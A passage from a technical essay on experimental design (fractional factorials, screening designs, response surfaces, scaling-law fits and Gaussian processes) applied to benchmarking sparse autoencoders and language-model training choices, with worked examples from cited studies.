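A design's *resolution* is the length of the shortest term in its defining relation, written as a Roman numeral.

| Resolution | Example | Main effects are aliased with | Two-factor interactions are aliased with |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | 3 factors in 4 runs, C = AB | Two-factor interactions | Main effects |
| IV | 4 factors in 8 runs, D = ABC | Three-factor interactions | Each other |
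| V | 5 factors in 16 runs, E = ABCD | Four-factor interactions | Three-factor interactions |

*Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives a resolution IV example in which chemists varied acid concentration, catalyst concentration, temperature and monomer concentration to improve a product's stability. Eight runs give clear main effects if there are no three-factor interactions. But the acid × catalyst interaction has the same column in the design as temperature × monomer, so the chemists could detect that one of these interactions was present but not which.

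A poor choice of generator lowers the resolution without saving any runs. With five factors in 16 runs, E = ABCD gives resolution V, but E = AB gives only resolution III, because A then has the same column as BE. *Fractional factorial designs* uses an intermediate choice, $I = BCDE$, in an experiment on springs. This design has resolution IV, with BC aliased with DE, BD with CE, and BE with CD. However, it protects factor A well, because A is aliased only with the five-factor interaction, and each two-factor interaction involving A is aliased only with a four-factor interaction.

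MathWorks' *Fractional Factorial Designs* uses software to find a resolution IV design for six factors in 16 runs, with the generators E = BCD and F = ACD. Using this design for the six data settings of SynthSAEBench would take 80 trainings for five SAE types, instead of 320 for a full grid. However, the 15 two-factor interactions would share seven columns, with CD, BE and AF all in the same one.

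### Screening many factors

Experimenters who begin with a long list of factors may want to know only which ones to study further. R.L. Plackett and J.P. Burman published designs for this purpose in 1946. Their number of runs is a multiple of four, and 12 runs are enough for up to 11 factors. pyDOE's *Plackett-Burman Designs* recommends them only when main effects are of interest, because two-factor interactions heavily contaminate the main effects.

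In the 12-run design, each estimated main effect includes plus or minus one third of every interaction between two other factors. With 11 factors, there are 45 such interactions for each main effect. Their contributions may largely cancel, but a few large interactions can make an unimportant factor look important or hide an important one.

The results are easier to interpret if most factors do not matter. JMP's *Plackett-Burman Designs* says that the design often becomes a full factorial once the experimenter drops the unimportant factors. In the 12-run design, any two remaining factors form a complete grid with three runs per cell. Any three form a complete grid of eight cells, four of which are run twice.

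Sometimes the experimenter cannot run all the combinations that an ordinary fraction requires. In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) design screening experiments for the components of a language model's prompt, such as worked examples or an instruction to check the answer. Long prompts can reduce accuracy, so every run includes exactly $k$ of the $p$ components. This rules out ordinary fractions, which contain runs with different numbers of components. It also makes the design's columns dependent, because the levels of the other components determine the level of the last one. Xie and colleagues therefore search by computer for plans in which all components appear about equally often, and so do all pairs of components.

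### Follow-up runs

If a result is ambiguous, the experimenter can keep the first fraction and add runs that separate the aliased effects. *Generators and defining relationships* gives the example of a four-run experiment with C = AB, in which factor C seems to have the opposite effect from what the experimenters expected. This could be due to C or to the interaction AB. Running the other four cells completes the grid and separates the two effects.

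With more factors, completing the grid may take too many runs. pyDOE's *Improving Fractional Factorial Design Resolution* describes a *mirror-image foldover*, which repeats the fraction with every level reversed and raises the resolution from III to IV. Reversing all levels flips the sign of every main-effect column but not of any product of two columns. If the first fraction estimates A + BC, the mirror image estimates A − BC, and averaging them leaves A.

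This does not help with Rocke's design, because the product ABCD keeps its sign when all four levels reverse and the mirror image consists of the same eight runs. The chemists would need to reverse just one factor to get the other half of the grid. If they cared about only some of the aliased interactions, they could add fewer than eight runs. NIST describes *three-quarter designs*, which use 12 of the 16 cells for four factors and can extend an existing fraction to separate particular interactions.

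Follow-up runs are unusually convenient with synthetic data, because someone testing SAEs can generate the missing cells the next day with the same code. A farmer running a field trial has to wait for another season, with different weather.

### The premises that justify fractions

A fraction gives the right answer if the effects it ignores are small. Statisticians usually rely on three premises:

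- *Sparsity of effects*: only a few of the possible effects are large. This has nothing to do with data sparsity.
- *Dominance of low-order effects*: main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than those among three or more factors.
- *Heredity*: interactions mostly involve factors that also have main effects.

*Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler, 2025) notes that experimenters commonly assume the second premise when they have little prior knowledge. An assumption made on that basis can be wrong.

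Li, Sudarsanam and Frey checked all three in a 2006 survey of 113 data sets from published factorial experiments, mostly in engineering. They classed about 41% of main effects as active, meaning distinguishable from noise, compared with 11% of two-factor interactions and about 7% of three-factor interactions. A two-factor interaction was active about a third of the time if both of its factors had active main effects, about 5% of the time if only one did, and less than 1% of the time if neither did.

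Heredity therefore held well. Low-order effects also dominated, but the drop from two-factor to three-factor interactions was small. Five factors have ten three-factor interactions, so it would not be surprising if at least one were active. Sparsity held much more clearly for interactions than for main effects.

Whether an effect counts as active also depends on how precisely the experimenter can measure it. JMP points out that with enough runs, many or even most effects become statistically significant, and it treats sparsity as a matter of finding the largest ones. Tests on synthetic data have little noise, so they will probably detect many more effects than the survey did.

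*System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006), a thesis on the same survey data, also reports that most active two-factor interactions are *synergistic*, which bears on interference between features. When the experimenter uses the main effects to raise the response, the interactions raise it further, but when the experimenter uses them to lower it, the interactions generally counteract the decrease. The product of two numbers behaves this way. If the product is 1, doubling one number adds 1, but doubling both adds 3 rather than 2. Halving one subtracts 0.5, but halving both subtracts 0.75 rather than 1.

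### When the response is a product

The variance of the interference between features is such a product, with the data's L0 and the average squared strength multiplied together and divided by the number of dimensions. Suppose an experiment doubles the data's L0 from 17 to 34, doubles the average squared strength from its default, and cuts the dimensions from 768 to 256. The formula gives these effects on the variance:

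| Effect | Size |
|---|---|
| Fewer dimensions | 2.07 |
| Data L0 | 1.38 |
| Squared strength | 1.38 |
| Data L0 × dimensions | 0.69 |
| Squared strength × dimensions | 0.69 |
| Data L0 × squared strength | 0.46 |
| All three | 0.23 |

Low-order effects dominate and heredity holds, but the interactions are too large to ignore. A four-run half fraction of these three factors could not separate the main effect of the data's L0 from the interaction of the other two. The estimated effect of L0 would be either 1.38 + 0.69 = 2.07 or 1.38 − 0.69 = 0.69, depending on which half the experimenter ran. A resolution V design would avoid this error.

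How fast the effects shrink depends on the range of levels. If raising a factor multiplies the response by $r$, bringing that factor into an interaction multiplies the size of the effect by

$$\frac{r-1}{r+1}.$$

This is one third for a doubling, one half for a tripling and 0.82 for a tenfold increase. Narrow ranges therefore make the premise safer. Taking logarithms removes these interactions from the variance, but not necessarily from scores such as F1.

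The premise fails completely when a factor switches the outcome on or off. Shyamal and colleagues write $\alpha_T$ for the extra outcome when all the treatments in a set $T$ are present, and show that the coefficient of any effect $S$ in the usual −1/+1 model is

$$\beta_S = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{\alpha_T}{2^{|T|}}.$$

If an outcome occurs only when all of $k$ treatments are present, the sum has a single term and every coefficient equals $\alpha/2^k$, so the interaction among all $k$ factors is as large as any main effect. Box's rabbits and Bal's error with sparse data and short training are examples with $k = 2$. With five factors, a half fraction that contains the one exceptional cell doubles the estimate of every main effect, and the other half shows no effects.

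So the premises are reasonable for interference over moderate ranges. They are much less reasonable for failures that need several conditions at once, and a fractional design may omit the cell where such a failure occurs.

### Sixteen of thirty-two language models

A recent study of language models can be used to check these premises in machine learning. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, applied the half fraction described above to five published improvements. The baseline is an eight-layer model with 51 million parameters, trained on about 300 million tokens of web text. The response is the model's loss in predicting held-out text, in nats per token, where lower is better.

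| Switch | Change when on |
|---|---|
| G | A gate on the output of each attention layer, with narrower feed-forward layers to pay for its parameters |
| M | The Muon optimiser for the hidden weight matrices, with its own learning rate |
| S | Extra normalisation around each sub-layer |
| E | Mixture of experts: in seven layers, a router picks three of 32 small sub-networks for each token |
| H | Gated DeltaNet, a layer with a running memory, in place of six of the eight attention layers |

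Some of these switches change several properties at once. In particular, E roughly triples the total number of parameters, so its effect includes the benefit of a bigger model.

The defining relation is $I = GMSEH$. It selects the cells with an odd number of switches on: five with one switch, ten with three, and one with all five. Sengupta trained each of them with two random seeds, for 32 runs in total, and fitted a model with one coefficient for each switch and one for each pair of switches:

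$$\text{loss} = b_0 + \sum_i b_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} b_{ij}\, x_i x_j + \text{noise}.$$

Here $x_i$ is +1 if switch $i$ is on and −1 if it is off. Each effect is a difference between two averages of eight runs,

$$\text{effect}_A = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{c=1}^{16} z_{Ac}\, y_c,$$

where $y_c$ is the loss of cell $c$ at one seed and $z_{Ac}$ is that cell's −1 or +1 in the column for effect $A$. An effect is therefore twice its coefficient $b$.

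| Effect | Alias | Mean | Seed 0 | Seed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | GMSH | −0.0983 | −0.0964 | −0.1001 |
| M | GSEH | −0.0506 | −0.0486 | −0.0526 |
| H | GMSE | −0.0365 | −0.0369 | −0.0361 |
| S | GMEH | −0.0194 | −0.0190 | −0.0198 |
| G | MSEH | +0.0018 | +0.0021 | +0.0015 |
| MH | GSE | +0.0122 | +0.0106 | +0.0139 |
| GM | SEH | +0.0116 | +0.0108 | +0.0124 |
| SE | GMH | −0.0111 | −0.0124 | −0.0099 |
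| ME | GSH | −0.0092 | −0.0094 | −0.0090 |
| GE | MSH | −0.0068 | −0.0073 | −0.0063 |
| GS | MEH | −0.0052 | −0.0063 | −0.0041 |
| SH | GME | +0.0030 | +0.0027 | +0.0033 |
| GH | MSE | +0.0012 | +0.0042 | −0.0018 |
| MS | GEH | −0.0004 | +0.0014 | −0.0021 |
| EH | GMS | +0.0003 | +0.0012 | −0.0005 |

Sengupta estimated the noise from repeated runs of the same cell to judge which of these differ from zero. The standard deviation between runs was $\hat\sigma = 0.0036$. With 32 runs, the standard error of a mean effect is $\hat\sigma/(2\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.0013$. Allowing for 15 comparisons gives a margin of ±0.0043. This assumes the errors are independent and equally large in every cell, and two seeds are too few to establish this.

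Ten of the 15 effects exceed the margin, so effects are not sparse here. Main effects dominate, with the largest eight times the size of the largest interaction. Heredity holds only in its weaker form, because each of the six interactions above the margin involves at least one switch with a clear main effect, but three of them also involve the gate, which has no clear main effect. An experimenter who dropped the gate after looking only at main effects would have missed those three interactions.

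Sengupta concludes that the large gains mostly combine, with smaller interactions that repeat across seeds. The table supports this for the cells in the fraction, which do not include the baseline with every switch off.

### The gate on its own

Sengupta did train that baseline separately, and adding the gate to it reduced the loss by 0.019 at seed 0. Averaged over the fraction, the gate instead increased the loss by 0.0018. Interactions with the other switches could explain the difference, and the fitted model allows a check. With the other four switches off, each of the gate's interactions enters with a minus sign, so the model predicts that adding the gate changes the loss by

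$$G - (GM + GS + GE + GH) = 0.0018 - (0.0116 - 0.0052 - 0.0068 + 0.0012) = +0.0010.$$

The main effects and two-factor interactions estimated from seed 0 alone give a predicted change of +0.0007. The observed change was −0.019, about 0.020 lower.

Run noise is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The model has 16 coefficients for 16 cells, so it reproduces the gate-only cell exactly, and the entire error is in its prediction for the baseline. At a single seed, that prediction has a standard deviation of $\hat\sigma$, and so does the baseline run itself. The gap's standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt{2} \times 0.0036 \approx 0.005$, and the gap is about four times that. The baseline run could still be an outlier, which could be checked with one more run at a second seed.

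Higher-order effects therefore probably matter, though we can't tell which ones from the gap alone. By the alias relations, the gap equals the sum of the ten three-factor interactions, minus the sum of the five four-factor interactions, plus the five-factor interaction. If all 16 contributed equally, each would be only about 0.00125, well below the margin. The gap could also come from one or two larger effects. Some of the 16 don't involve the gate and enter only because they are aliased with its effects.

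This does not change the main conclusions. For example, a single four-factor interaction would have to be about as large as the whole gap to cancel the average benefit of extra normalisation. The predictions for combinations outside the fraction are less reliable. The model should underestimate the benefit of each switch added alone by about the same 0.020, since all five comparisons use the same baseline. For the mixture of experts, it predicts a benefit of about 0.07, but the true figure is probably closer to 0.09.

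The gate's value in the full recipe is also uncertain. With the other four switches on, the model predicts that adding the gate raises the loss by 0.0018 + 0.0008 = 0.0026, with a standard error of about 0.003. Sengupta did not run that four-switch combination and rightly draws no conclusion about it. Training a model with that combination would be a better way to decide whether to keep the gate than relying on the prediction.

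### A noise estimate that was six times too large

Before the second set of runs, Sengupta had 16 losses and 16 coefficients, which left no data for estimating noise. Lenth's method, published in 1989, estimates noise without extra runs by assuming that most true effects are zero, so the spread of their estimates reflects only noise. It multiplies the median size of the estimated effects by 1.5, discards effects larger than 2.5 times the result, and repeats the calculation on the rest.

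In the seed 0 column, the median effect size is 0.0094, and 1.5 times that is 0.0141. Dropping effects larger than 2.5 × 0.0141 = 0.035 removes E, M and H. The median size of the remaining 12 is 0.0068, and multiplying by 1.5 gives a standard error of 0.0102. The standard error of a single-seed effect is $\sigma/2$, so the implied noise between runs, $\sigma$, is about 0.020, more than five times the 0.0036 measured from repeated runs.

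The method treated those 12 effects as noise, but seven of them are above the repeated-run margin. These real effects inflated the noise estimate, so the first analysis could distinguish only E, M and H from zero. It missed extra normalisation and all six interactions.

Li, Sudarsanam and Frey used Lenth's method in their survey too. In experiments with many real effects, the method would have classified some of the smaller ones as inactive, so the survey's percentages of active effects may be too low. Effects may be less sparse in general than the survey suggests.

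### Computer-generated designs for many levels

The rules for generators work best when every factor has two levels. If factors have different numbers of levels, such as five SAE types and three dictionary sizes, a computer can choose the cells instead. The experimenter writes down a model and turns each possible cell into a row of numbers, one for each coefficient. The computer then looks for the set of rows $X$ that maximizes the determinant of $X^\top X$. The corresponding cells form a *D-optimal* design. A larger determinant means less joint uncertainty in the coefficient estimates.

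*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) used this method to study systems that look up documents before answering a question. Its eight factors, such as how to split the documents and how to rank the results, have between two and five levels. A complete grid would have 30,720 cells. A model with every main effect and two-factor interaction needs 232 coefficients: one for the mean, 22 for main effects and 209 for interactions. The computer started from 242 random cells and kept swapping cells as long as this increased the determinant.

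The 242-run design had only ten runs to spare, and Levy and colleagues completed 167. They dropped 63 runs that used GraphRAG, an indexing method that had shown no benefit in a separate test, and another 12 failed. Even without GraphRAG, the model has 212 coefficients, more than 167 runs can determine. The paper says in places that all 28 pairs of factors remain estimable, but this is true only if one examines each pair separately. The missing runs had much less effect on the estimates of the main effects.

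Levy and colleagues planned to test whether interactions explain at least 20% of the variance in how faithful the answers are to the documents, once main effects are removed. They had even fewer usable configurations for faithfulness, and they could not fit the full model to one average per configuration. Instead, they estimated this share in two other ways, getting about 4% from individual answers and 43% from averages for each configuration and benchmark. They withdrew the first estimate as invalid because answers from the same configuration are not independent tests of it. They kept the second only as a sensitivity check and reported the hypothesis as not confirmed.

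Levy and colleagues' most striking result did not depend on the D-optimal design. The three largest retrieval gains, measured one at a time, add up to 47%, but a system that combined all three techniques improved by only 17%. That system also differed from the baseline in other ways, so the shortfall is not purely an interaction among the techniques. They could measure that interaction by testing just the eight combinations of the three techniques, with everything else fixed.

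## Response surfaces: curves, peaks and thresholds

A retrieval technique is either part of a system or not, so two levels describe it completely. But most properties of synthetic data are quantities, such as the data's L0 or the number of dimensions. Between two levels of a quantity, the response can bend, peak or drop suddenly, and an experiment with only those two levels won't show this. A *response surface* is a function, fitted to runs at several levels, that predicts the response over a range of settings.

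### A peak between the end points

Plascencia's first ten cells contain such a peak. Five of them differ only in the weight of the L1 penalty, with half of the pairs nested and 256 latents in each SAE.

| Penalty | Median best cosine | Features (of 256) with a cosine of at least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.472 | 2.2 |
| 0.0003 | 0.512 | 9.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.572 | 15.4 |
| 0.003 | 0.727 | 23.1 |
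| 0.01 | 0.584 | 0.0 |

The cosines and the feature counts are both highest at a penalty of 0.003. An experiment that ran only the first and last penalties would miss this peak, and the strong penalty would look better on cosine while the weak one looked better on feature count.

In a two-level design, running more seeds at the end points would not help detect curvature. With levels written as −1 and +1, the square of a factor is 1 in every run. A squared term therefore has the same column as the constant, and curvature is aliased with the mean.

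With all five penalties, we can fit a parabola. Let $x = \log_{10}\lambda + 3$, so that the penalties 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 lie at −1, 0 and 1. Least squares gives

$$\hat{y} = 0.615 + 0.087x - 0.082x^2.$$

The parabola peaks at $x = 0.53$, a penalty of about 0.0034, close to the best one tested. Its predicted height is only 0.64, below the observed 0.73, because a parabola is symmetric, while these cosines rise slowly over more than a factor of ten in the penalty and then fall steeply.

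With only the three evenly spaced penalties, the fitted peak moves to 0.0043 and its height drops to 0.59. Three levels are enough to show that a peak exists and roughly where it is, but the height is badly wrong. Fitting only the three largest penalties gives a peak of 0.73 at 0.0032. That curve passes through all three points exactly, so those points can't be used to test it. A few more runs between 0.001 and 0.01 would test it.

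### Climbing first, then fitting a curve

The usual method for several factors comes from Box and Wilson (1951). Box was a statistician and Wilson a chemist, and they were looking for the best conditions for chemical reactions. They expected the method to be useful wherever experimenters run their experiments in sequence and the error is fairly small. Tests of SAEs on synthetic data meet both requirements.

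The experimenter starts with a small two-level design in a limited region, fits a flat surface and moves in the direction where it rises fastest. The textbook chapter *Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis* gives an example from chip manufacturing, where engineers wanted to etch material at about 1,000 ångströms per minute. They varied the electrical power and the gap between two electrodes.

| | Gap 1.2 cm | Gap 1.6 cm |
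|---|---|---|
| 275 watts | 775 | 670 |
| 325 watts | 890 | 730 |

They also made four runs at the *centre point*, with a gap of 1.4 cm and a power of 300 watts, where the rate averaged 751. The fitted surface was $758.75 - 66.25x_1 + 43.75x_2$, where $x_1$ is the gap and $x_2$ the power, both coded from −1 to +1. It rises fastest towards a smaller gap and more power. Three further runs in that direction produced rates of 845, 950 and 1,040, close to the predicted 854, 949 and 1,044.

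Centre points also give a check for curvature. If the surface is flat, or only twisted by an interaction, the average of the corners should equal the response at the centre. Here the corners average 766, which is 15 more than the centre. The four centre runs have a standard deviation of about 25, which gives the difference a standard error of about 18, so there is no sign of curvature. With several factors, the check estimates only the sum of their squared terms, so it cannot show which factor is responsible, and an upward bend in one factor can cancel a downward bend in another.

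### The second-order model and its design

Near a peak, a flat surface is no longer adequate, and the experimenter fits a second-order model:

$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j + \sum_j \beta_{jj} x_j^2 + \sum_{j<k} \beta_{jk} x_j x_k + \text{noise}.$$

A quadratic response surface model adds a squared term for each factor to the main effects and two-factor interactions. With $m$ factors it has $1 + 2m + m(m-1)/2$ coefficients, which is 6 for two factors and 21 for five. Each factor needs at least three levels, so a complete grid for five factors has at least 243 cells.

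A *central composite design* needs far fewer. It combines three kinds of points:

| Points | Cells with five factors | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Corners: every factor at −1 or +1 | 16 | Main effects and interactions |
| Axial points: one factor moved up or down, the rest at the centre | 10 | Curvature of each factor |
| Centre, run several times | 1 | Noise and overall curvature |

The 16 corners can be the half fraction with E = ABCD, which has resolution V, the minimum for this design according to JMP's *Central Composite Design*. The experimenter can run the corners first and add the axial points later if the centre runs suggest curvature.

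The axial points often lie further out than the corners. Course notes from Montana State University derive the distance that makes a design *rotatable*, meaning that its predictions are equally precise in every direction from the centre. This distance is the fourth root of the number of corner runs, so it is 2 for 16 corners. Each factor then has five levels. For the number of dimensions in SynthSAEBench, these could be 384, 543, 768, 1,086 and 1,536, which are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale around the default of 768.

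Changing one factor at a time in both directions from the default produces the centre and the axial points. With five factors, those 11 cells are enough to estimate the constant, the five linear terms and the five squared terms, but none of the ten interactions. Published one-factor slices are therefore a usable start, and adding 16 corners would complete the design. Each slice needs points on both sides of the default, which the SynthSAEBench slice through firing probabilities lacks.

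### Reading a peak or a ridge

*Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis* uses this fitted surface as an illustration:

$$\hat{y} = 100 + 5x_1 + 10x_2 - 8x_1^2 - 12x_2^2 - 12x_1x_2.$$

The response at the centre is 100. From there, changing $x_1$ alone raises the response to at most 100.8, at $x_1 = 0.31$, and changing $x_2$ alone raises it to at most 102.1, at $x_2 = 0.42$. If the gains added up, making both changes would give 102.9. Instead, the response is 101.3, which is worse than changing $x_2$ alone.

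The true peak is where both slopes are zero. Let $b$ be the list of linear coefficients, and let $B$ be a matrix with the squared-term coefficients on its diagonal and half of each interaction coefficient off it. The slopes are zero at

$$x_s = -\tfrac{1}{2} B^{-1} b,$$

which here is the point (0, 0.42), with a response of 102.1. The eigenvalues of $B$ measure how sharply the surface bends along its main axes. If all are negative, the point is a peak, and if all are positive, it is a low point. Mixed signs mean a saddle, which rises in some directions and falls in others.

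In this example the eigenvalues are −3.7 and −16.3, so the surface falls 4.4 times as fast along one axis as along the other. The axis with the slower fall runs towards higher $x_1$ and lower $x_2$. If its eigenvalue were close to zero, the surface would be a *ridge*, along which the response hardly changes.

Ridges also allow a sharper test of the earlier suggestion that interference alone determines how the data's L0 and the number of dimensions affect F1. If it does, F1 depends only on $\log L_0 - \log D$. The second-order expansion of any smooth function of that difference has equal coefficients on the two squared terms and an interaction coefficient of −2 times that value. The matrix $B$ then has an eigenvalue of zero, and the ridge runs in the direction in which both factors grow by the same percentage. A central composite design in these two factors, with equal logarithmic steps, would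 show whether the fitted coefficients have this pattern.

A fitted peak needs some caution because the formula for $x_s$ almost always returns a point, even when the real response has no peak. If the point lies outside the tested range, it is only a suggestion about where to test next.

### The joint scaling law

Interpretability researchers already fit response surfaces, which they call *scaling laws*. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from GPT-4. They varied the total number of latents $n$ and the number $k$ that can be active on each sample, and measured the reconstruction error relative to always predicting the mean activation. Their fit, with natural logarithms, was

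$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\log k - 0.017\log n - 0.042\log k \log n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\log k}.$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and its exponent has two linear terms and an interaction but no squared terms. The second term is the error that would remain with an unlimited number of latents. Gao and colleagues restrict the law to small $k$, because reconstruction becomes trivial when $k$ approaches the number of dimensions.

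The interaction means that the first term falls in proportion to $n^{-(0.017 + 0.042\log k)}$. This exponent is about 0.13 for 16 active latents and 0.22 for 128, so additional latents reduce the first term faster when more of them can be active. The whole loss behaves differently, as these values calculated from the formula show:

| Active latents | 32,768 latents in total | 1,048,576 latents in total | Difference | Ratio |
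|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.47 | 0.36 | −0.12 | 0.75 |
| 128 | 0.39 | 0.28 | −0.12 | 0.71 |

The larger dictionary lowers the loss by about the same amount in both rows, so there is practically no interaction between these levels on the original scale. The interaction appears only in the ratios.

Exponents also rise with $k$ in other fits from the same period. For SAEs trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an increase from 0.12 to 0.18.

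*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) agrees with Gao and colleagues on the sign of the interaction when the whole SAE is used, even though the corresponding coefficient in its law is +0.02 instead of −0.042. The law has a third factor, the number $g$ of latents kept when one uses only the first part of a trained SAE, and the +0.02 applies when the full SAE grows while $g$ stays the same. Using the whole SAE means setting $g = n$, which adds the −0.10 interaction between $k$ and $g$, for a total of −0.08. An interaction coefficient is therefore only meaningful together with a list of what the model holds constant.

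### Two widths cannot reveal a floor

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted the law separately to each of the 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 published SAEs. The width exponent varied considerably between layers, so the coefficients for GPT-4 describe only one layer of one model.

Most layers had SAEs of only two widths, which is too few to reveal a floor because a floor shows up as a bend in the curve of loss against width. Zaher and colleagues therefore fitted a curve with no floor to every layer, and estimated floors only at the six layers with at least three usable widths.

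Leaving the floor out of a fitted curve makes the exponent too small. In the GPT-4 formula, the first term has an exponent of 0.18 with 50 active latents. Fitting a curve without a floor to the total loss at only 16,384 and 131,072 latents would give an exponent of 0.10.

This affects the paper's comparison between Gemma and GPT-4. Five sixths of the way through the Gemma models, the exponent fitted without a floor is about 0.03 below the GPT-4 value of 0.18, which was fitted with one. Zaher and colleagues suggest that the closeness of the two values may reflect a similarity between architectures, and they mention the missing floor as one reason for the gap. But the GPT-4 exponent fitted without a floor is closer to 0.10, so the Gemma and GPT-4 exponents are less similar than they appear.

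### Testing a surface on runs it has not seen

In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) mapped a response surface for SAE training that reuses stored activations. They tested all 96 combinations of four dictionary sizes, three training budgets and eight degrees of reuse. Increasing the dictionary from 16,000 to 128,000 latents raised the best explained variance by 0.034 at the smallest budget and by 0.067 at the largest.

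Their model is

$$\text{EV} = E_\infty - A D^{-\alpha} - B N_{\text{eff}}^{-\beta},$$

where $D$ is the dictionary size and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of training samples, with repeats counting for less than fresh ones. They compared a version with the same discount for every dictionary size with one in which the discount depends on size, which is an interaction. The second version fitted clearly better, even after a standard penalty for its extra coefficient. By its coefficients, the benefit of repeats fades over about 24 repeats with 16,000 latents but only about 8 with 128,000.

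Koriagin and colleagues then left out part of the grid and predicted it from the rest, which is a much harder test than matching the runs used for fitting. A model fitted to the smallest and largest budgets predicted the middle one with a typical error of 0.003. Predictions for the largest dictionary, made from the three smaller ones, were accurate at the largest budget but less so at the others, where that dictionary was under-trained. The researchers trained only one SAE per cell, so the grid does not show how much of the remaining error is random variation between seeds.

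### Boundaries where the response drops

Quadratic surfaces change gradually, so they describe sudden drops poorly. Suppose SAEs recover every feature at the three lowest of five evenly spaced levels and none at the two highest. The best-fitting parabola predicts recovery rates of 106%, 97%, 74%, 37% and −14%. The first and last are impossible, and the other three don't clearly show where the drop occurs.

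Such drops are common in the theory of superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) includes *phase diagrams* that show how a small network handles a feature, depending on how sparse the features are and how much that feature counts in the loss. Sharp boundaries separate the regions where the network does not represent the feature, gives it its own dimension, or stores it in superposition.

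Another boundary appears in sparse recovery, where the feature directions are known and the task is to identify the active features. David Donoho and Jared Tanner studied a standard optimisation method for this with random directions. They found that it nearly always succeeds until the number of active features reaches a limit, then nearly always fails. The change is more abrupt in larger problems. Shi and colleagues note that sparse optimisation can succeed when the number of dimensions is roughly proportional to the number of active features, while a single linear map that works for every combination needs nearly the square of that number.

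I used the standard formula for large problems to compare this limit with two of the synthetic data sets.

| Data | Active features at the limit | Data L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plascencia: 256 features in 64 dimensions | About 17 | 4 to 8 |
| SynthSAEBench: 16,384 features in 768 dimensions | About 117 | 34 |

Both data sets are well inside the region where recovery should work if the directions are known and there is no noise, so something else must explain why almost nothing was recovered in Plascencia's grid. An SAE also has to learn the directions, and its encoder makes a single pass, whereas the optimisation method can search.

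Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that the single-pass SAE they analyse recovers the features when these are so sparse that they almost never fire together. It does not recover them in general, because features with opposite directions partly cancel when both fire. This kind of failure increases gradually with the firing rate, so the same data can produce a sharp boundary for one method and a gradual decline for another.

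A surface can also have a crease, where it is continuous but its slope changes suddenly. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies SAEs on data where a feature can be a curved shape, such as a circle, instead of a single direction. An SAE can keep reducing its loss by covering a common shape with more and more latents, which leaves fewer for rare features.

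In their model, the frequency of the feature with rank $i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with $n$ latents is $n^{-\beta}$. As the total number of latents grows, the total loss falls as a power law whose exponent is the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Raising $\alpha$ therefore increases the exponent one for one until $\alpha$ reaches $\beta$, and then has no further effect. Once $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, the number of features found grows more slowly than the number of latents. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

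A quadratic fitted across this crease would smooth it out and make $\alpha$ appear to matter a little everywhere. Michaud and colleagues could not determine which side of the crease real SAEs are on. Their SAEs did not cover a toy shape in this way when its points also varied in distance from the origin.

### Logistic models

If each run either succeeds or fails, a *logistic model* is more suitable than a quadratic. It applies the usual linear formula to the logarithm of the odds:

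$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_{12} x_1 x_2.$$

The predicted success rate $p$ stays between 0 and 1, and a large coefficient produces a steep drop. The boundary is where the right-hand side is zero, so $p$ is 50%. Without the interaction term, the boundary is a straight line, and a second factor can only shift the drop. Such a shift could be enough to explain the later drop that Bal saw with more features per dimension. With the interaction term, the boundary can curve.

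Fitting a logistic model requires runs close to the boundary. If every run on one side succeeds and every run on the other fails, the boundary could lie anywhere between them, and the estimated steepness grows without limit. Each run added in the middle of this gap halves it, so four successive runs reduce it to a sixteenth. Very close to the boundary, where the outcome varies between seeds, each setting needs several runs. Adding runs this way doesn't help if no run succeeds, as in Plascencia's grid, because there is no boundary to fit.

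### Gaussian processes and space-filling samples

An experimenter who does not know the shape of the surface can use a *Gaussian process*, which assumes only that similar settings give similar responses. A common choice for the correlation between the responses at two settings $x$ and $x'$ is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_j \frac{(x_j - x_j')^2}{\ell_j^2}\right).$$

A Gaussian process predicts the response at an untested setting as a weighted combination of the observed responses, usually giving nearby runs the most weight. It also gives an uncertainty, which grows with distance from the runs. Each length $\ell_j$ describes how far factor $j$ can move before the response changes much, so a factor with a very large $\ell_j$ has little effect on the response. The textbook chapter *Historical Perspective* describes Gaussian processes, a method borrowed from geostatistics, as the standard substitute for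 computationally demanding simulations.

With the five penalties and little noise between seeds, a Gaussian process would pass close to the observed 0.727, which the parabola missed by 0.09, but it would still be uncertain in the gaps on either side. Sharp drops are a problem for Gaussian processes too, because each length scale $\ell_j$ applies to the whole range. A length scale short enough to fit the drop makes predictions for the flat parts unnecessarily uncertain. Fitting each side of the boundary separately avoids this.

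Gaussian processes work best with runs spread throughout the range, while a central composite design leaves large gaps. The review *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (2025) links their performance to the *fill distance*, the largest distance from any possible setting to the nearest run. A *Latin hypercube*, a popular way to spread runs, divides each factor's range into as many intervals as there are runs and places one run in each interval. With 25 runs and two factors, a grid tests five levels of each factor, while a Latin hypercube tests 25. If only one factor matters and its effect has a threshold, the Latin hypercube locates that threshold about five times as precisely.

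### Why random sampling is not enough

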